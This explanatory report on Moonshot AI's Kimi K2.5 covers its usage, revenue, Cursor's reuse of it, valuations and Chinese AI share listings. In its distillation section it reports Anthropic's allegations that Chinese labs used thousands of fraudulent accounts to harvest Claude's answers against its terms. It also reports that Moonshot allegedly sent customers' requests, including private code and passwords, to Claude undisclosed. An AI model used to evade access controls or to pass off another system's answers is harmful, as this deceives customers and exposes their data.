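The first row comes from the news site Aigazine, which does not date the week. MiniMax M2.5, released on 11 February, is missing from its top four, so the week was probably earlier. K2.5 processed about 29% of the tokens that went to those four models. Its share of all OpenRouter traffic was lower, since customers also used many other models.

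The monthly totals in KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage* average about a trillion tokens a week for K2.5. CGTN's late-February figure is well below that, so use was probably falling by then, unless CGTN counted an incomplete week. M2.5 processed more tokens than K2.5 that month, although it was available for only about half of it. OpenRouter's customers can easily change models, so a high rank may not last.

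Gülen (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* that Chinese models had 61% of OpenRouter's token consumption in late February. That figure probably covers only the most popular models. KrASIA gives a similar share, nearly two-thirds, for the top five alone. Asplund writes in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's traffic in March to more than half by the summer.

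OpenRouter also carries only an estimated 1 to 2% of the world's language model tokens and attracts people who prefer open models, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). OpenRouter's rankings leave out everyone who used K2.5 through Moonshot's chatbot, bought access directly from Moonshot or ran a downloaded copy.

OpenRouter warns in its *AI Model Rankings* that token counts do not measure users or spending. K2.5 needed more tokens than Claude Opus 4.5 for the same work and cost far less per token, so it could rank higher without doing more work or bringing in more money.

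### Downloads and revenue

None of these reports gives a download count for K2.5, and one would be a poor guide to the model's use, because a hosting company can serve thousands of customers from one download and a research group may download the model several times but hardly run it. Few individuals have the hardware to run K2.5, while many more can run the small Qwen models that contribute to Alibaba's download totals.

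Revenue is better evidence that people valued the model. Companies like Moonshot usually report annual recurring revenue, which projects current income from subscriptions and usage over a year. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) cites the Chinese news outlet Jiemian as reporting that Moonshot passed US$100 million in early March, or about $8.3 million a month. Demand quickly strained Moonshot's computing capacity, and some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority.

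The figure passed $200 million in April, according to Wang Xinyu, a partner at Meituan Longzhu, whom TechNode (2026) quotes on both milestones. Wang had an interest in presenting Moonshot well because Meituan Longzhu led an investment round in the company. Fortune (2026) traces the $200 million figure to Moonshot's financial adviser, which had a similar interest. Jiemian relied on unnamed people, and none of these accounts is audited.

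OpenRouter probably contributed only a minor part of this income. Suppose that nine-tenths of K2.5's February tokens there were input, at $0.60 per million, and one-tenth output, at $3:

4.02 million × (0.9 × $0.60 + 0.1 × $3.00) ≈ $3.4 million

Moonshot would have received less than that, because other companies also host the model. The rest of its monthly income must have come from direct customers and subscribers. This fits a report in EqualOcean, a business news site, that paid subscriptions drove most of the growth.

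Meanwhile, Kimi's chatbot was losing users. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that its monthly users fell by 55%, to about 9 million, by the end of 2025. Sacra also reports that Moonshot's overseas revenue overtook its domestic revenue in February 2026. Moonshot was therefore earning more from paying customers, many of them abroad, while losing much of its free audience at home.

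EqualOcean credits both K2.5 and its successor K2.6 for the growth in recurring revenue to $200 million, so the figure does not show how much each model earned. It also excludes costs, which matter for a company that was short of computing capacity, and depends on customers continuing to pay at the current rate. It may miss much of what other companies earn from K2.5, since anyone can build a product on the published weights.

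### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI programming tool, built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The company's launch post in March 2026 did not mention Kimi. A developer called Fynn then published an internal label from Cursor's API that referred to Kimi K2.5, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

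Other users pressed Cursor for an explanation, and the company confirmed that it had started from K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said in defence that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that Cursor should have named Kimi in the launch post and said it would be clearer about the origin of future models.

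Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and wrote that it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

Under the licence, Cursor could build on K2.5 for free but had to display the model's name if Cursor exceeded the size thresholds. Moonshot confirmed in its statement that Cursor had permission, but did not mention this condition or say whether the partnership replaced it. The statement therefore does not establish whether Cursor should have displayed the name from the start.

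Robinson's estimate compares amounts of computation, not their effects. A model learns most of its language and general knowledge in base training, without which Cursor's later training would have had little to build on. Cursor used Moonshot AI's K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, released on 18 May. As a programming company, it had a clear reason to test the alternatives carefully, so its choice is good evidence that K2.5 was a strong starting point.

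Fortune names other American users, including DoorDash, which gave some simpler work to K2.6, and the AI company Thinking Machines, which used Moonshot's K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using the same technique, training one model on another's outputs, without permission.

### The February allegation

In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Answers that include reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's outputs during reinforcement learning.

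Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some let others distil them too. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that DeepSeek permits distillation from R1 and used R1's answers to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. Anthropic's terms do not let competitors distil Claude, and the company does not sell access to it in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got around these restrictions with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

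| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming agents, tool use, orchestration |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, programming, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about 1%.

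### What the account records can establish

Anthropic can see where requests come from, what they contain and when they arrive. It linked data attached to Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. MiniMax's traffic matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms.

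If these details are right, they are strong evidence that all three companies used Claude systematically and against its terms. Outsiders can't check the details, because Anthropic published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records.

Some of the traffic may have been ordinary testing. Developers test rival models before a release, and Moonshot measured many of Claude Opus 4.5's scores itself. Testing an agent can take hundreds of exchanges per task, but testing is unlikely to account for 3.4 million exchanges. Anthropic also says the requests differed from normal use in their volume, structure and narrow focus.

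Anthropic's records are much weaker evidence of what Moonshot did with Claude's answers. They don't show which answers Moonshot kept, which model it trained on them or how much that model improved. Anthropic gives no dates for Moonshot's campaign and does not name K2.5. The campaign's targets match abilities Moonshot was adding to K2.5, particularly vision and agent work, but most developers were working on the same things. Moonshot says in its technical report that K2.5's fine-tuning examples came from its own models and human annotators.

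The number of exchanges can't settle the matter either. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million would total 17 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 15 trillion it used to turn K2 into K2.5. Even a share that small could matter, because developers fine-tune models on far less data than they use for general training, and a small set of good examples can change a model's behaviour considerably.

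Moonshot would have to train two copies of a model to measure the gain, one with Claude's answers and one with an equal amount of other data, and compare their scores. Anthropic wrote in September that its research had found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It published no scores from that research, and the gain would depend on what the model being trained could already do.

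### Alibaba, Z.ai and the later charges

Anthropic extended the accusation to Alibaba in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, Anthropic told senators and White House officials that people linked to the Qwen team had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. ICT Business' *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Gaining Illicit Access to Claude* puts the volume at more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

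In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies, including Zhipu (Z.ai), and gave figures for five. The last column below shows each total divided by the length of the period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
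| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total overlaps with the June figure, so adding the two would double-count some of the activity. The totals are much higher than February's, but Anthropic had improved its detection since, so they don't show how fast the practice was growing.

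All the activity in the table took place after January, so it cannot have contributed to Kimi K2.5 or Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Anthropic says that Alibaba collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it for Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, after Qwen3-Max-Thinking and less than two weeks before the first Qwen3.5 model, so Alibaba had little time to use it for that model. Alibaba released Qwen3.6 before May, so the exchanges in the table fit Qwen3.7 better than the two earlier generations.

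Anthropic separately alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some of the requests contained private company code and working passwords. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that their requests were going to Claude.

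If this is true, anyone who judged Kimi by its online service in those months may sometimes have been judging Claude. This could also affect benchmark results obtained through that service, but not tests of a downloaded copy, which runs only on Moonshot's weights.

The US government and OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of distillation. In a joint advisory of 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies claimed that distillation is "the core" of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale.

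A second developer's complaint makes it less likely that Anthropic misread its own records. It does not show that distillation was central to any developer's strategy, because that would require evidence of distillation's effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much the Chinese AI industry depends on the practice.

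### Replies and doubts

None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the February allegation. In September Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to 林. China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' accusations baseless and accused Washington of trying to monopolise the AI industry.

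Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic later named SenseTime among the seven companies and alleged that it had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

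The most specific reply came in July from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, after US officials accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Xian pointed out that the two models were publicly released only about two weeks apart (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). This is a good argument that Fable 5 wasn't the main source of K3's ability, since general training of such a large model takes much longer. It doesn't rule out earlier distillation from other Claude models, and Anthropic's September account of Moonshot mainly concerns Opus.

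Several AI experts quoted by Shen also found the charge against K3 poorly supported, and some pointed to Moonshot's technical innovations. Others argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so using it is not theft. The copyright argument concerns whether distillation is lawful, not how much a model gained from it.

Anthropic has its own interests in the dispute. It competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China. In February it argued that Chinese progress is not evidence that the restrictions have failed, because distillation explains a significant part of it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the publicity could also hurt the sale. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, told her that investors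 might worry about future profits if rivals can copy Claude cheaply.

The best general argument that distillation matters is based on differences in computing power. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers approach American results with far fewer resources. K2.5 fits that description if Epoch's estimates of training computation are roughly right.

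Other factors could also explain the saving. K2.5 came out half a year after GPT-5, so Moonshot could draw on more published research and better training methods, and it also developed its own. Claude's answers could have helped K2.5 write better code, but they would not have given Moonshot the reward formula for its agent swarm or the results of its experiments on when to add images.

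## Funding rounds and share listings

Investors continued to back Moonshot after Anthropic's accusations. The press reported that the company was valued at $4.3 billion in December 2025 and at about $50 billion by October 2026. Those figures come almost entirely from unnamed sources, because Moonshot is private and publishes no accounts. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January and have published audited results, so outsiders can compare their share prices with their income.

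### The $4.3 billion valuation

Moonshot raised $500 million in December at a post-money valuation of $4.3 billion, which means that the value includes the money just invested. The value before the investment (pre-money) and the investors' share of the company follow from those two numbers:

pre-money valuation = $4.3 billion − $0.5 billion = $3.8 billion

share sold = $0.5 billion ÷ $4.3 billion ≈ 11.6%

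IDG Capital led the round with $150 million, enough for about 3.5% of the company, and existing shareholders Alibaba and Tencent also took part, according to The Star's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026). Some of the 11.6% therefore went to existing investors.

The company's $4.3 billion valuation is the price of each new share multiplied by the total number of shares. Nobody offered that amount for the whole company. Investors in startups often receive preferred shares, which may let them get their money back before other shareholders, so the older shares can be worth less than the valuation implies.

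The $500 million Moonshot raised is better documented than its $4.3 billion valuation. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gave the amount in an internal letter of 31 December and added that the company held more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026). The valuation comes from the Chinese news outlet LatePost and from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Pandaily's *Kimi Raises $500M in Series C, Cash Reserves Exceed RMB 10 Billion* also attributes it to unnamed sources, possibly the same ones.

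The round closed almost four weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, so it cannot have been a response to the release. Investors may have known that a new model was coming, but Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, is a more likely reason for their interest. Yang credited that model with a fourfold increase in overseas income from Moonshot's API.

### Higher figures in January

The December valuation was out of date by the time K2.5 appeared. On 19 January, CNBC reported that Moonshot was about to close another round at a $4.8 billion valuation. SiliconANGLE's *China’s Moonshot AI to close on another massive funding round* (2026) notes that CNBC relied on two anonymous sources. Lin's *Moonshot AI lines up new funding at USD 4.8 billion valuation* adds that Moonshot did not comment and that the terms could still change. On 27 January, the day of the release, Bloomberg reported, citing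 one person, that Moonshot was seeking a valuation of up to $5 billion.

It is unclear whether either figure included the new money. If $4.8 billion was a pre-money valuation, the share price had risen about 12% since December. If it was post-money and Moonshot was raising another $500 million, the price had not changed, because $4.3 billion plus $0.5 billion is $4.8 billion. On the same assumptions, a $5 billion valuation would mean a rise of 16% if pre-money or 5% if post-money. The January reports are therefore stronger evidence of demand for Moonshot's shares than of a large rise in their price.

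### Zhipu and MiniMax go public

Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares one day apart and together raised almost $1.2 billion.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Money raised | $558 million | $619 million |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Price after the first day | HK$131.50 (up 13%) | HK$345 (up 109%) |
| Market value on 19 January | about $13 billion | about $15.2 billion |
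| Revenue in 2024 | 312 million yuan (about $45 million) | $30.5 million |
| Revenue in 2025 | 724 million yuan (about $105 million) | $79.0 million |
| Loss in 2025 | 4.72 billion yuan (about $680 million) | $1.87 billion before tax |

MiniMax priced its shares at the top of the planned range, but the shares it sold were worth about $1.3 billion by the end of the first day, so the company could probably have charged more. The amounts raised come from an AFP report on SpaceDaily, *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026). The first-day prices come from Wang (2026), *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*, and RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026).

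The figures for Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, come from its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, more than four times its revenue. It earned nearly three-quarters of that revenue by installing models on customers' own machines.

MiniMax's *Accountants’ Report on Historical Financial Information*, part of its listing documents, shows a loss of $512 million on revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, but $313 million of that loss was a change in the accounting value of financial liabilities. MiniMax had issued preferred shares that investors could convert or redeem, and it had to record them as a liability. As the company became more valuable, that liability grew, and MiniMax booked the increase as a loss although it paid nobody. Its day-to-day operations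 used $209 million in cash over the same period, which is a better measure than the loss of how fast it was spending money.

The full-year loss in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) implies that the company lost about $1.36 billion in the last three months of 2025. Most of that loss probably came from the same accounting effect, since MiniMax's ordinary costs were far too small to explain it.

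MiniMax earned most of its income abroad, as Moonshot later did. Caixin (2026) puts the overseas share at 73% for the first nine months of 2025. It also reports that MiniMax ranked tenth among model developers worldwide by 2024 revenue, with only 0.3% of the market.

Bloomberg wrote in January that Moonshot trailed MiniMax and Zhipu in commercialisation, but gave no figures for Moonshot. Moonshot may have caught up soon afterwards. It was reportedly earning about $8.3 million a month by early March, while MiniMax's revenue averaged about $8.5 million a month in the last quarter of 2025 and Zhipu's averaged about $8.8 million a month over the whole year. But MiniMax and Zhipu were also growing, and auditors had checked their figures but not Moonshot's.

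### How listed prices affect private companies

A private company has no daily share price, so investors often value it by comparing it with similar listed companies. A common method is to divide a listed company's market value by its revenue, then multiply the private company's revenue by that ratio. On 19 January, Zhipu was worth about 124 times its 2025 revenue and MiniMax about 192 times. At Zhipu's ratio, a company with $100 million in yearly revenue would be worth $12.4 billion.

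Moonshot passed that level of annual recurring revenue only in March, but the calculation shows why $4.8 billion could seem cheap. In *Alibaba-Backed Moonshot AI Valuation Jumps to $4.8B*, Ticong (2026) says this is why valuations across the sector move in clusters. The successful listings also made it more likely that Moonshot's investors could one day sell their shares on the stock market.

Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, reports that rival startups used stock options and their high valuations to lure researchers away from DeepSeek. DeepSeek, which had relied on Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, raised outside money for the first time in June, when it took in $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Liang put in 20 billion yuan (almost $3 billion). Commercial investors such as Tencent accepted non-voting shares that they could not sell for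 five years, a sign of strong demand.

### From $20 billion to $50 billion

The table lists Moonshot's reported valuations. Every figure in it rests at least partly on unnamed sources.

| Reported | Valuation | Includes the new money? | Moonshot's newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $4.3 billion | Yes | K2 Thinking |
| 19 January 2026 | $4.8 billion | Not stated | K2 Thinking |
| 27 January | up to $5 billion | Not stated | K2.5 |
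| May | $20 billion | Yes | K2.6 |
| June | $30 billion | No | K2.6 |
| July | $31.5 billion | Probably not | K3 |
| July, same round | $35 billion | Probably yes | K3 |
| July to October | about $50 billion | No, in the July reports | K3 |

Meituan, the food delivery company, led Moonshot's May round of about $2 billion. Moonshot had nearly closed that round when it began early talks about the next one, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026). TechNode reports that the $30 billion valuation Moonshot sought was pre-money.

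Quartz puts Moonshot's July valuation at $31.5 billion, while Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion*, reports that the company raised more than $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion. The two figures probably describe the same deal, since $31.5 billion plus $3.5 billion of new money is $35 billion.

KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO* reports that Moonshot wanted a pre-money valuation of $50 billion in its last private round before a listing. By October, Kitson (2026) treated the round as complete in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, although Moonshot had not published the terms.

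Yang wrote in December that Moonshot was in no hurry to list. In July the company told investors that it might list within six months, and in early September LatePost reported that it had applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. A confidential application lets regulators examine a draft prospectus before the public can see it, so the filing did not make Moonshot's accounts public.

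Moonshot first had to replace its overseas holding company with a Chinese one to satisfy regulators. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) put the planned share sale at $3 billion. Kitson later reported that Moonshot might seek up to $5 billion in the first quarter of 2027. Kitson also wrote that Chinese agencies had reportedly opened data security investigations into Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could delay the listing.

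### K2.5 or K3?

Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, after most of the rise in its valuation. Comparing each pre-money valuation with the previous post-money one gives a rough measure of the change in share price, because it leaves out the new money:

December to May: ($20 billion − $2 billion) ÷ $4.3 billion ≈ 4.2

May to June: $30 billion ÷ $20 billion = 1.5

June to July: $31.5 billion ÷ $30 billion ≈ 1.05

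July to the $50 billion round: $50 billion ÷ $35 billion ≈ 1.4

The price therefore rose about sixfold before K3 and by about 50% afterwards. The sixfold estimate is somewhat too high if Moonshot sold other shares between December and May, as the January reports suggest. The June figure was only a target, and investors may not have accepted it without K3.

Lv's sources attributed the enthusiasm for the July round largely to K3. K3 seems to have affected the amount raised more than the valuation. Moonshot had sought up to $2 billion in June and raised more than $3.5 billion in July, at a valuation only 5% above its June target.

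Some of the earlier rise in Moonshot's valuation can be credited to K2.5, because the company's recurring revenue passed $100 million and then $200 million in the months after the model's release. But K2.6 also contributed to that growth, and the listed companies' shares were rising sharply. By June, Zhipu's share price had risen to more than 25 times its offer price, a much larger increase than that in Moonshot's valuation. Moonshot's valuation might well have risen several times over even with a less successful model.

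The evidence for K3's effect on sales is more direct. KrASIA cites reports that daily sales rose sixfold after its release, and Sacra reports that more than 70% of new users then came from outside China. Moonshot also charged five times as much for K3 as for K2.5, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so income could rise faster than use.

### Are the prices justified?

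Dividing a company's value by its yearly revenue shows how much growth investors are paying for in advance. The revenue figures below are of different kinds, so the ratios are only roughly comparable.

| Company and date | Value | Yearly revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 19 January | $15.2 billion | $79 million, actual for 2025 | 192 |
| Zhipu, 19 January | $13 billion | $105 million, actual for 2025 | 124 |
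| Moonshot, May | $20 billion | $200 million, projected from April | 100 |
| Moonshot, July | $35 billion | $300 million, projected from June | 117 |
| Zhipu, 31 August | $71 billion | $1.6 billion, projected from August | 44 |
| Moonshot, October | $50 billion | $2 billion, target for the end of 2026 | 25 |

Zhipu provides the best evidence that the growth is real. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier. API income grew more than 27-fold and made up 86.5% of the total. In August alone, Zhipu's revenue was roughly 900 million yuan, almost as much as in the first half of the year, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). So although Zhipu's shares cost far more in August than in January, they were cheaper relative to its current income.

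According to China Daily (2026), JP Morgan's Olivia Xu said in the spring that Zhipu had raised its token price by 83% since the start of the year while demand accelerated. She took this as a sign that customers were paying for quality. China Money Network reports that Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi.

The argument that prices are excessive starts from costs. Zhipu's API business had a gross margin of 24.6% in the first half, meaning that about three-quarters of its revenue went on providing the service. At August's rate of income, that margin would produce:

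$1.6 billion × 24.6% ≈ $390 million a year

Zhipu was spending about $640 million a year on research and development. Even its August income would have covered only about three-fifths of that, before any sales and administrative costs. Its adjusted loss, which excludes accounting effects like those at MiniMax, grew from 1.75 to 1.96 billion yuan in the first half. Its revenue was well below the 1.35 billion yuan analysts had forecast, although its operating loss was smaller than they expected, according to JRJ's *智谱上半年营收9.539亿元 同比增长约400%* (2026).

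Competition makes long-term forecasts risky. *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (吕, 2026) reports that Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, said rivals soon catch up with any lead on a single ranking. Customers can switch models easily, and other companies can host Moonshot's open-weight models, though K3's licence requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot first.

Moonshot's valuation is harder to defend than Zhipu's, because nobody outside the company knows its margins or losses. China Money Network calculated in *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for $30 Billion IPO in Hong Kong* (2026) that a $30 billion valuation was 100 times Moonshot's recurring revenue. Moonshot would need revenue of $3.5 billion a year, almost 12 times its June rate, for its July valuation of $35 billion to equal ten times revenue, which is still a high ratio for most companies.

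The ratio of 25 for October depends on Moonshot reaching its target of $2 billion. That is possible, since a sixfold increase from June's rate would give $1.8 billion if it lasted. But sales in the days after a popular release are a poor guide to a whole year, and K3 strained the company's computing capacity. Using the last figure reported before K3, $300 million, the ratio would be 167.

### The fall in share prices

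Zhipu's shares peaked at HK$2,980 on 22 June, when the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion). By 31 August they had fallen 60%, to HK$1,195, which was still more than ten times the January offer price. The company's income was rising rapidly, so buyers in June had evidently expected even faster growth, or expected others to pay more for the shares.

Much of the fall therefore came before the wider drop in AI shares in the autumn. The Chinese companies' shares then fell again. These are losses during the trading day, so the shares may have recovered some of them by the close.

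| Date | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | more than 10% | more than 13% |
| 23 November | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 25 November | more than 10% | more than 8% |

The figures come from Eastmoney's *港股大模型概念股走低 MINIMAX跌超13%*, TMTPost's *港股人工智能股多数走弱，MINIMAX跌超7%* and Yicai's *港股大模型股震荡走低* (2026), none of which gives a cause for the falls. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, which may have worried shareholders of its smaller rivals. The losses on 23 November also extended to chip companies, with GigaDevice falling 5.5% and Biren 4.5%.

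Moonshot's $50 billion valuation did not move with these prices, because a private company's valuation usually changes only when it sells more shares. Investors reportedly agreed to the valuation before prices fell in November. Comparisons with listed companies made Moonshot look cheap in January, but they could lower the price it gets when it lists.
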